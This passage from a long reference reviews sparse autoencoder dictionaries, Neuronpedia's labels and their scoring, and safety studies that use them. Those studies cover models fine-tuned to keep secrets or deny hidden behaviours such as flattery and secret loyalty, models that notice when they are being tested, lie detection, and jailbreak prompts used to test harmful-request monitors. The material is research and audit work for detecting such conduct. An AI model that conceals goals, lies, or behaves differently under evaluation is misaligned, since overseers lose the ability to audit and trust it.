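None of these labels shows whether a deception latent becomes active when the model itself is lying, which is what a safety researcher most wants to know about it. The Pile consists of text written by people rather than by the model, so a latent that tracks deception as a topic would get the same label as one that tracks the model's own dishonesty.

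### What users can do on the site

Neuronpedia runs the models on its own hardware, so its tools need "no setup and no GPU", according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. Users can type a sentence on a latent's page and immediately see which tokens activate it. They can also search the whole collection, either by comparing a query with the labels or by running a passage through a model to see which latents respond most strongly. The second kind of search doesn't depend on the labels. Neuronpedia saves the search results, and users can share them by link.

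To steer a model, a user picks a latent and a strength and sends a message, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide. The site then shows the normal and steered replies side by side. A negative strength suppresses the latent. Users can also upload their own directions, such as one from a linear probe. The limit of 240 steering requests an hour is enough for a small experiment.

For larger jobs, researchers can access the data through an API or download all the examples and labels for a dictionary. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* page has full exports for some dictionaries. Researchers can request others by email, and the team can usually provide them within 48 hours.

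Browsing still takes much guesswork. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes users who have to try dozens of dictionaries, one per layer, to find where a model represents a concept. Queries are also ambiguous, since "interest" can mean a bank rate or a hobby. The ConceptViz system, built on Neuronpedia's data for Gemma 2 2B, suggests better queries and ranks the layers by how well their labels match. It inherits any mistakes in those labels, but users can also test latents on their own text.

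### A large collection with a small team

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it first became a game in which players explained neurons. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, at Joseph Bloom's suggestion, Neuronpedia dropped the game and began helping researchers who worked with SAEs. It opened its API that March.

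When Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, its public data covered 11 models and totaled about 4 terabytes, including more than 60 million latents and other concepts, 50 million explanations and 3 billion stored activations. By October 2026, the site listed 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately, and over 5 terabytes of data. Its search covered 50 million latents and other directions, a narrower count than the 60 million reported in 2025.

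Neuronpedia relies mainly on grants, and its named supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic. Many other people's work depends on it. For example, when Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, it used Neuronpedia for the interactive demo instead of building its own. Lin wrote in 2025 that collaborations were "bottlenecked on our engineering resources", which was one reason for opening the code. Anyone can now run a private copy and load the public data into it, so the stored examples and labels could survive if the project lost its funding, but somebody would have to pay for the GPUs that run live testing and steering.

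### How a label gets a score

The usual way to check a label is to ask whether it lets a second language model predict where the latent is active. The most widely used open tool for this is delphi, from the research group EleutherAI. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe its pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens through a model and showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages for each latent, with the activating tokens marked. Llama wrote a label. A scoring model then used the label in one or more tests:

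- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether they are the right ones.
- In simulation, an older and much more expensive test, the scorer predicts the latent's value on every token.

A label that gives the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so it helps to run both. When people rated 81 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, so the automated scores are informative but far from a substitute for human judgement.

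For its fuzzing scores, Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page specifies 100 passages in which the latent is active, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 in which it isn't. The score is the average of two rates:

score = (true positive rate + true negative rate) ÷ 2

A scorer that gets 90 of each hundred right therefore gets a score of 0.9, while guessing gets 0.5. Because half the test passages activate the latent, a label can score well even if it is much too broad. Suppose only one passage in 1,000 activates the latent in ordinary text. Among 100,000 passages, a scorer with the same error rates would judge that the label fits 90 of the 100 activating ones, but also 9,990 of the others. Fewer than 1% of the passages judged to fit the label would activate the latent.

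Labelling latents has become much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later put the cost at $200 per million latents. Scoring the labels costs more, at $676 per 100,000 latents for fuzzing with an open model. At these prices, labelling 50 million latents would cost $10,000 and scoring the labels about $340,000. This may be why scores are rare on Neuronpedia. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found only one dictionary there with large-scale stored fuzzing runs, for GPT-2 small. Of the first 1,200 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary, 12 had a stored run.

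Chen also found a flaw in the test itself. Neuronpedia's code for building fuzzing tests marks more tokens in the false examples than in the true ones, on average 3.6 against 1.9 in the GPT-2 runs. A simple rule can exploit this by counting marks and ignoring the label. Given the number of marks in the false examples, this rule scored 0.969 on 500 randomly chosen latents, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. A version without that information also scored higher than the language models on 500 fresh latents, 0.902 to 0.844, but the result on a small set of Gemma runs was inconclusive.

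The language models did not necessarily rely on the cue. When Chen removed it and re-tested one stored scorer, the score stayed about the same. On passages without such cues, another model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the latents' real values when it read the correct labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels between latents. The labels therefore carry real information, but it is hard to tell how much from a fuzzing score of 0.84 alone. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, so scores from two papers may not be comparable.

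### High scores on models that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the copies unable to predict text. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

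In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test can produce low scores. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes along which token it received, so an SAE can learn latents for single words, which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there stand for more abstract concepts, but in random models it stayed low. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds a similar problem when the SAE itself is partly random,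 since such SAEs stay competitive on several standard measures.

Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation. Their result concerns average scores, which can't show that a dictionary has captured that computation. For an individual latent, the practical worry is that it may have a label such as "deception" when it responds mainly to the word "lied".

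### Latents that miss what their labels describe

Scoring a label on existing examples can't find every text that should activate a latent but doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for these failures in a million-latent Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated it and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

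Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair, the researchers mixed texts the latents hadn't responded to with real examples and showed them to judges who didn't know which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's usual examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

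The six percent figure comes from only about a fifth of the 10,000 latents that Tian and colleagues sampled. They excluded latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the text was shortened, which probably favours simple latents. Wider dictionaries had more specific latents, but those latents were less sensitive on average. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. For example, a general latent for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a narrower algebra latent activates instead. In the same way, a general deception latent could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

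Tian and colleagues left labels out of their prompts after early trials in which adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because labels were often too general. A failed test can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the latent is unreliable, or both. When Kruger checked Gemma 4 labels on fresh examples, only about a third held up, but the check can't show whether the labels, the latents, or both were at fault.

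### Better labels

Labels can be unreliable partly because of the examples given to the labelling model. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise but failed to describe weaker ones. Sampling across the whole range of activations gave better scores on average, though some labels became too vague to be useful.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead try to prove labels wrong by looking for sentences that closely resemble a latent's activating examples but don't activate it. For a label such as "deception", a sentence about an honest mistake is a harder test than a random one about football. They also break labels into components, so that a label can describe a latent with several distinct meanings.

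Other researchers have automated the whole cycle. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes explanations, another writes texts to test them, and a third reads the resulting activations before the next round. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. If several different explanations do equally well, it reports all of them and marks the latent as having more than one meaning. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the labelling model itself, with a reward based on the latent's real activations. These methods need more computation per latent than a single prompt, so they suit a researcher studying 20 candidate latents better than a site labelling 50 million.

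Another way to improve labels is to describe what a latent does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma 2 9B latent that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern and its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed intervention scoring, which measures whether steering a latent makes its label easier to guess from the text the model writes. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some latents that seem meaningless may have the wrong kind of label.

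The same distinction helps to explain an odd result in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026). Of 140 Gemma 3 latents that separated good summaries from bad ones when the model acted as a judge, 27 had no label on Neuronpedia. Among the rest, the largest group of labels concerned numbers, and few concerned quality. The number labels may well have been correct, since the judge was about to write a numerical score, but they described that score rather than the assessment behind it.

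In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer a latent's effect on the output from the weights, without example texts. They call a latent semantic if the tokens it promotes are closely related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average, about a quarter of the latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualified, though the share depends on the chosen cut-offs. To test the method, they switched off 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a non-semantic latent of matched size that was active at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers only latents with an obvious effect on particular words. Many of the others may contribute to intermediate computations that neither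 method describes.

### Checks before relying on a label

Existing labels may be enough for a study that uses them only to sort latents into broad groups. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers given only the text of Neuronpedia's labels could recover categories based on the latents' activations more often than chance. A claim about one latent needs more care. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, uses Neuronpedia's labels only to check labels that the researchers produced from the examples themselves.

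A safety researcher who wants to rely on a label should do at least the following, most of which is possible on the site:

1. Read weak activations as well as the strongest ones, and check which text the examples came from. Labels based on the Pile may not hold for chat or for an agent's reasoning.
2. Write new texts that fit the label and count how many activate the latent. Twelve are too few for a monitor, since a latent that misses 22% of such texts would still pass all twelve about one time in 20. It takes 59 texts to bring that figure down to 5%.
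3. Try to break the label with near misses. For a deception latent, these would include honest discussions of lying, fiction about liars and lies that contain none of the usual words. Cases in which the model itself gives an answer it has reason to know is false are the most important, and the hardest to collect.
4. Run the latent on ordinary text from the intended setting, without balancing the examples, to see how many of its activations would be false alarms.
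5. Where the latent misses a text, search for other latents that are active on it. A group of narrow latents may cover the concept better than the one with the most promising label.
6. Suppress the latent and see whether the behaviour changes, then do the same with an unrelated latent of similar strength. If both have the same effect, the label has not explained the behaviour.

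## What safety research have public dictionaries made possible?

Researchers have used downloaded dictionaries to study hallucination, hidden knowledge, auditing and the effects of fine-tuning, mostly on Gemma models with no more than 9 billion parameters. The clearest result concerns how a model recognises that it lacks information about a person or a work. In the auditing studies, investigators got some useful evidence from dictionaries, but more from methods that needed fewer resources. Most of this research could have gone ahead without a public release, though more slowly, and circuit tracing depends on releases most.

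### How a model recognises what it doesn't know

Language models often invent facts about obscure people and works, but sometimes decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal behind this difference in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope's dictionaries for every layer of both models.

"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" first established which names each model knew. Each model filled in facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Names in between were dropped.

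They then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name, and gave every latent a score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A latent that is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85 for players. To find general latents, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types. If the same latent scored only 0.4 for songs, it would be ranked by the 0.4. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. Even at Gemma Scope's smallest width, the search covered about 426,000 latents across the 26 layers of the 2B model.

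The best latents were in the middle layers. One was active on two invented names, the player "Wilson Brown" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Another, found with the scores reversed, was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the latents for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and the latents for known names less often.

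To test whether the chat model uses this signal, Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names while steering it. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, for all four types, and removing that direction from the model made it decline much less often. When they raised the known-name latent instead, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. They also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads that carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer. Raising the unknown-name latent made these heads attend less to the name.

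A second experiment looked for signs of error in cases where the model does answer. Gemma Scope has no dictionary for the 2B chat model, so the researchers used one that Joseph Bloom had published for the chat version of Gemma 2B, from the previous generation. Its best latent had an AUROC of 73%, meaning a 73% chance of ranking a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but too weak to rely on for catching errors. In ordinary text, the latent was active on passages about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as the cause of a fire.

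The steering result also needs some caution because the added direction was about twice as long as the activation. The experiment shows that the model can respond to this signal, but the removal experiment is better evidence of how much the signal matters at normal strength. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the team repeated the work using Llama Scope. All the questions were short and factual, and errors in a long summary or a legal argument may have other causes.

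### Recovering a secret word

A model might also have learned something that it won't reveal. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a test case with a known answer. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the Gemma 2 9B chat model to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each copy had its own secret word, which appeared nowhere in its training conversations or prompt, so it had to infer the word from the hints it was learning to give. The copies also learned never to confirm a correct guess.

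The researchers downloaded one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 32, with about 16,000 latents. They averaged each latent's value over a model's reply, took the strongest latent or the strongest five, and matched each to a word. They compared this with several other methods. One was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into predictions of the next token, so it needs access to the model's activations but no dictionary. The simplest was to show the hints to another model, Gemma 3 12B, and let it guess.

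| Method | Guesses per reply | Copies whose word came up in at least one of ten replies | Replies that gave the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Beginning the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | 1 | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 1 | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% | 16.5% |
| Dictionary | 1 | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% | 35% |
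| Dictionary | 5 | 55% | 35% |

The dictionary recovered some secrets, but a model that read only the hints did far better with a single guess. Cywiński and colleagues argue that guessing from hints won't work on a model that conceals a goal, because it wouldn't be trying to give useful clues. They also suggest that the logit lens has an advantage here because each secret is a single token.

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They kept the Taboo game and added a Gemma 2 9B model that assumes the user is of a particular gender but denies knowing it. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow a Base64-encoded instruction in its prompt without ever revealing it. They chose these models partly because public dictionaries existed for them.

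In each trial, a smaller model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus evidence from one of the methods being compared. For the dictionaries, the researchers ranked latents by this score:

score = average activation × log(1 ÷ share of tokens on which the latent is active)

The second factor gives more weight to rare latents. A latent active on one token in 10,000 counts four times as much as an equally strong one active on one token in ten.

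Evidence from the dictionaries raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Evidence taken in the same way from the original models gave little or no help, so the signal came from the secrets. But writing the start of the model's answer for it, which requires no access to activations, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and Base64 secrets. The dictionaries had a further disadvantage on direct questions, because a model can refuse to name its secret without retrieving it, and its activations may then contain no evidence of the secret.

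The team also had to correct an earlier draft, in which they had trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, so methods that read activations looked unrealistically good at the Taboo game. For the final version, the team mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The 20 models in the first study had also trained only on the game, so the dictionary's 55% there may be inflated.

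### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In both secret-word studies, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, which a real auditor often wouldn't. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it.

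The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and use one other tool, then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every target model, or nearly 900 times for each tool.

The dictionary tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for layer 50. It ran the target model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents at each token. Another language model then discarded the tokens whose latents shared no theme, since they were probably noise.

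With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue. The dictionary provided "little benefit on any target model type". Some other tools that read or changed activations helped, but mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned it from example conversations were harder to audit.

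Sheshadri and colleagues think part of the problem is how the agent uses its tools. An agent may ignore a tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or see good evidence without forming the right hypothesis from it. The dictionary was also at a disadvantage in this test because it describes the original Llama model, before anyone instilled a hidden behaviour, and because Goodfire had removed the latents it considered harmful. A generic prompt may also fail to bring out a behaviour like secret loyalty. A stronger investigator that could choose its own prompts might get more from the same dictionary. Still, the dictionary did worse in this test than in the Taboo game, and this test is closer to a real audit.

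Results for direct lie detection are similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) used dictionaries for Gemma 2 27B to separate honest from deceptive answers and found no clear improvement over raw activations, except in some tests where the pressure to lie involved harm.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects one. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters could tell if a conversation came from a test or from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance.

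Much of this apparent skill was sensitivity to format. When the researchers varied a prompt's format separately from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well fell to about chance. Yet linear probes on the models' activations still separated test prompts from others with an AUROC above 0.98, even after rewording that pushed the models' own answers below chance. Steering along such directions changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not.

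A probe can detect a difference without showing what the difference consists of, so Nayan and colleagues used Gemma Scope to investigate what their probe had detected. They compared the probe's direction with the directions of individual latents and checked which latents were more active on test prompts. If the closest latents represent multiple-choice layouts, for example, the probe has probably learned to detect formatting.

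Public dictionaries influence which models researchers examine, and the models with the best dictionaries aren't always the ones that show a behaviour most strongly. The behavioural tests covered 37 models, but the work on internals concentrated on Gemma 3 1B and 4B, partly because suitable dictionaries existed for them. The 1B model is in the size range where models could barely recognise a test. Qwen3-14B was the best at recognising tests, but its internals received less study.

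### What fine-tuning changes

Developers use fine-tuning to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the independent researcher Chopra (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to look for the concepts that this training alters. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the Gemma 3 1B chat model, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, and compared their activations with the original model's at layers 7, 13 and 22.

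Chopra measured the change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The raw activations barely changed direction, with similarities of at least 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a dictionary with about 262,000 latents, the similarity between the lists of latent values fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning.

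That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a dictionary can turn a tiny change into a large one. In the four-latent example from the start of this reference, suppose training moves an activation from (1, 0.71) to (1, 0.69). The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The dates latent stays at 0.8, but the French latent's score drops from 0.51 to 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5, so its value falls from 0.51 to zero. The cosine similarity between the two lists of latent values is then only 0.84. To show that fine-tuning changed meanings in particular, Chopra would have needed to compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size.

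Chopra also looked for the main directions in which the activations had moved and found the latents that these movements switched on or off most often. Neuronpedia supplied the labels for these latents, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted them into seven groups. Many of the latents had no obvious connection with the task. After training on logical inference, which involved no programming, 40% of the affected latents at layer 22 were code latents. After refusal training, only two of the 30 affected latents at layer 7 had labels related to safety, and none of the ten at layer 22 did.

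Chopra's main finding is that refusal training affects early layers more than late ones, with 30 altered latents at layer 7 and ten at layer 22. No other task showed this pattern. However, Chopra counted exactly ten latents for every unusual direction of movement, so the difference is only three directions against one. The finding comes from one small model, and there is no evidence that it would recur in a second training run, so it is a hypothesis worth testing rather than a result about safety training in general.

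Comparing dictionaries of three widths showed that some of the apparent side effects of fine-tuning depend on which dictionary a researcher uses. For the tool-calling model, the share of affected latents at layer 22 with labels unrelated to any assistant ability was 42.5% in the narrowest dictionary, 26% in the middle one and 12% in the widest.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

The studies described so far looked at latents one at a time, or at one layer at a time. An attribution graph shows how latents in different layers combine to produce a model's answer to a particular prompt. In May 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released software that builds these graphs for open-weight models, with an online version on Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works, using the example prompt "Fact: The capital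 of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B correctly continues with "Austin".

1. The software runs the model and puts a transcoder in place of each MLP block. Transcoders are never exact, so it adds an error term that makes up the difference, and the model's answer stays the same.
2. It fixes the attention patterns, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations. The input to each latent is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, error terms and the words of the prompt.
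3. It calculates every contribution by multiplying the earlier latent's value by a weight for the connection. Suppose a Dallas latent has a value of 5 and its connection to a Texas latent has a weight of 0.6. It contributes 3. If everything else contributes 1, three-quarters of the Texas latent's input comes from Dallas.
4. It repeats this for other latents and for the most likely next words. The result is a network of links from the prompt to the answer.
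5. It removes the weakest latents and links. A person then reads the examples for those that remain and groups latents with similar meanings.

In the finished graph, Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin. This suggests that the model computes the state as an intermediate step instead of linking Dallas directly to Austin.

A graph is only a hypothesis about how the model works, so Hanna and colleagues tested theirs. They made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found the latents for California. In the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the values of the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. As in the hallucination study, these changes are much larger than would occur naturally. But a general disruption of the model would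 be unlikely to produce "Sacramento", the answer that the graph predicts.

For the Dallas graph, the team used cross-layer transcoders it had trained itself. A second example used Gemma Scope. Gemma 2 2B normally completes the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto" ("basketball"). Its graph had separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the Spanish group, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the Gemma graphs available at launch used Gemma Scope's transcoders.

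The tools take little compute to run. Gemma 2 2B fits on a free Google Colab GPU. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that generating a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI now lists gpt-oss-20b and every size of Gemma 3 up to 27B as supported models.

Interpreting the graphs takes much more work. Each one covers a single prompt, and people do most of the labelling and grouping by hand. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Sometimes a large share of the answer passes through error terms, which have no interpretation. A graph could therefore leave out the step that a safety auditor is looking for.

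Both examples reproduce what Anthropic's researchers had already found in other models. Hanna and colleagues noted in November 2025 that there had been case studies of refusal, jailbreaks and unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer, but that nobody had yet used circuits to study any of these systematically. Later work has extended the method in other directions. For example, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares graphs from before and after editing a fact in a model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. So far, the software has let outsiders use a method that was once limited to a few laboratories, but it has produced little new evidence about safety.

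### What would have happened without the releases?

The table gives a judgement for each study, based on what its researchers needed and what they could have used instead.

| Study | What the researchers downloaded | Likely outcome without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues, on unknown names | Dictionaries for every layer of three models, and a few others | Slower, or done with probes |
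| Cywiński and colleagues, on Taboo | One dictionary for a 9B model | A few days slower |
| Cywiński and colleagues, on three kinds of secret | Dictionaries for a 9B and a 70B model | Much the same, perhaps with no dictionary for the 70B model |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, on audits | One dictionary for a 70B model | The same benchmark, perhaps without this tool |
| Nayan and colleagues, on test awareness | Dictionaries for two small models | Mostly unchanged |
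| Chopra, on fine-tuning | Nine dictionaries and their labels | Probably not done in this form |
| Hanna and colleagues, on attribution graphs | Transcoders for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B | A later start, probably with other models |

Training costs alone would have stopped few of these projects. By the arithmetic used earlier, narrow dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each trained on 4 billion tokens, would cost about $530 in rented computing. A dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, trained on 0.5 billion tokens, would cost around $150. But in 2024 few teams outside the large laboratories had the experience to train dictionaries that efficiently.

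A later study, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), examines what models know about politically sensitive Chinese topics. No suitable dictionary existed, so the researchers trained their own dictionaries, with about 65,000 latents, on 500 million tokens. This also let them remove passages about the sensitive topics from the texts used to label latents, so that the labels couldn't give away the answers. Someone who downloads finished labels would have to label the latents again to do this.

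Some studies could have used another method. Ferrando and colleagues already had lists of known and unknown names, which are enough to train a linear probe, so they could probably have found a similar direction without a dictionary. The dictionary let them see what else activates the same latent, which is how they learned that their error-predicting latent also responds to undisclosed information in news reports. In the secret-word studies, the alternatives were simpler and more successful.

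Attribution graphs have no such shortcut. Hanna and colleagues had the skills and computing power to train transcoders, and did so for several models. Most people who use their software have neither, and would probably give up on circuit tracing if they had to train their own.

The researchers' backgrounds also affect how well these studies show that releases help outsiders. Ferrando and Cywiński worked within MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and their co-authors included Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who helped build Gemma Scope. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work on circuit-tracer and AuditBench. These teams had expert advice as well as free dictionaries. Chopra, who worked alone, is closer to the kind of researcher a public release is meant to reach. The main weakness of Chopra's study is a missing control experiment, which an experienced colleague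 might have suggested.

### How many researchers use them?

There appears to be no published count of the safety studies that have used a public dictionary. The nearest figure is the 138 SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues had surveyed by October 2026. Their survey covers language processing in general, including translation, search and speech, and in many of the studies researchers trained their own dictionaries.

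Individual papers show that public dictionaries are still in use. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) draws on Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, and would have been a very large project if it had required training all these dictionaries. Neuronpedia lists several community projects from 2026, including one that looks for recurring patterns in attribution graphs and another that helps people replicate interpretability papers.

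Citation counts would overstate the contribution to safety, because papers cite these releases for many reasons:

- Some study the dictionaries themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests releases from DeepMind, Fudan and Alibaba to see how well they rebuild activations.
- Others have nothing to do with safety. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to study literary style.
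- A paper can borrow a method without using the released weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the circuit-tracer paper, but its authors trained their own transcoders for Gemma 3 4B.
- In others the dictionary plays a small part, as in the evaluation-awareness study, where most of the experiments didn't need one.

Download counts can overstate or understate use. A temporary Colab session may fetch the same files every time it starts, so one student can account for dozens of downloads. The count on DeepMind's own page also leaves out people who use Gemma Scope's transcoders through circuit-tracer, which loads a repackaged copy from another account, and people who work on Neuronpedia's website, who download nothing.

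## Do dictionaries find anything that simpler methods miss?

Dictionaries usually don't find anything that simpler methods miss when researchers already know what they are looking for. In most published comparisons, linear probes detect known concepts better than dictionaries do, and written prompts steer models better. The case for dictionaries is stronger when the goal is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but few studies have compared them with simpler methods for this use, and the results are mixed.

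### Detecting harmful requests

One of the main negative results came from Gemma Scope's developers. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect users who ask a model for something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to reveal deception or hidden goals, they should already let researchers do something useful that was hard to do without them.

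The team picked a task on which it expected SAEs to do well. A linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it trains on. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to do this. If those latents represent relevant concepts, such as violence or danger, the probe should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers trained probes at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They combined some harmful requests with one of four jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as ones asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. The 3,850 unfamiliar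 test prompts came from other datasets and included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fitted those examples well but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

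SAEs lose information, which is part of the problem. When the researchers trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single concept of this kind. The distinction matters little for a monitor, since only the probe found a usable direction.

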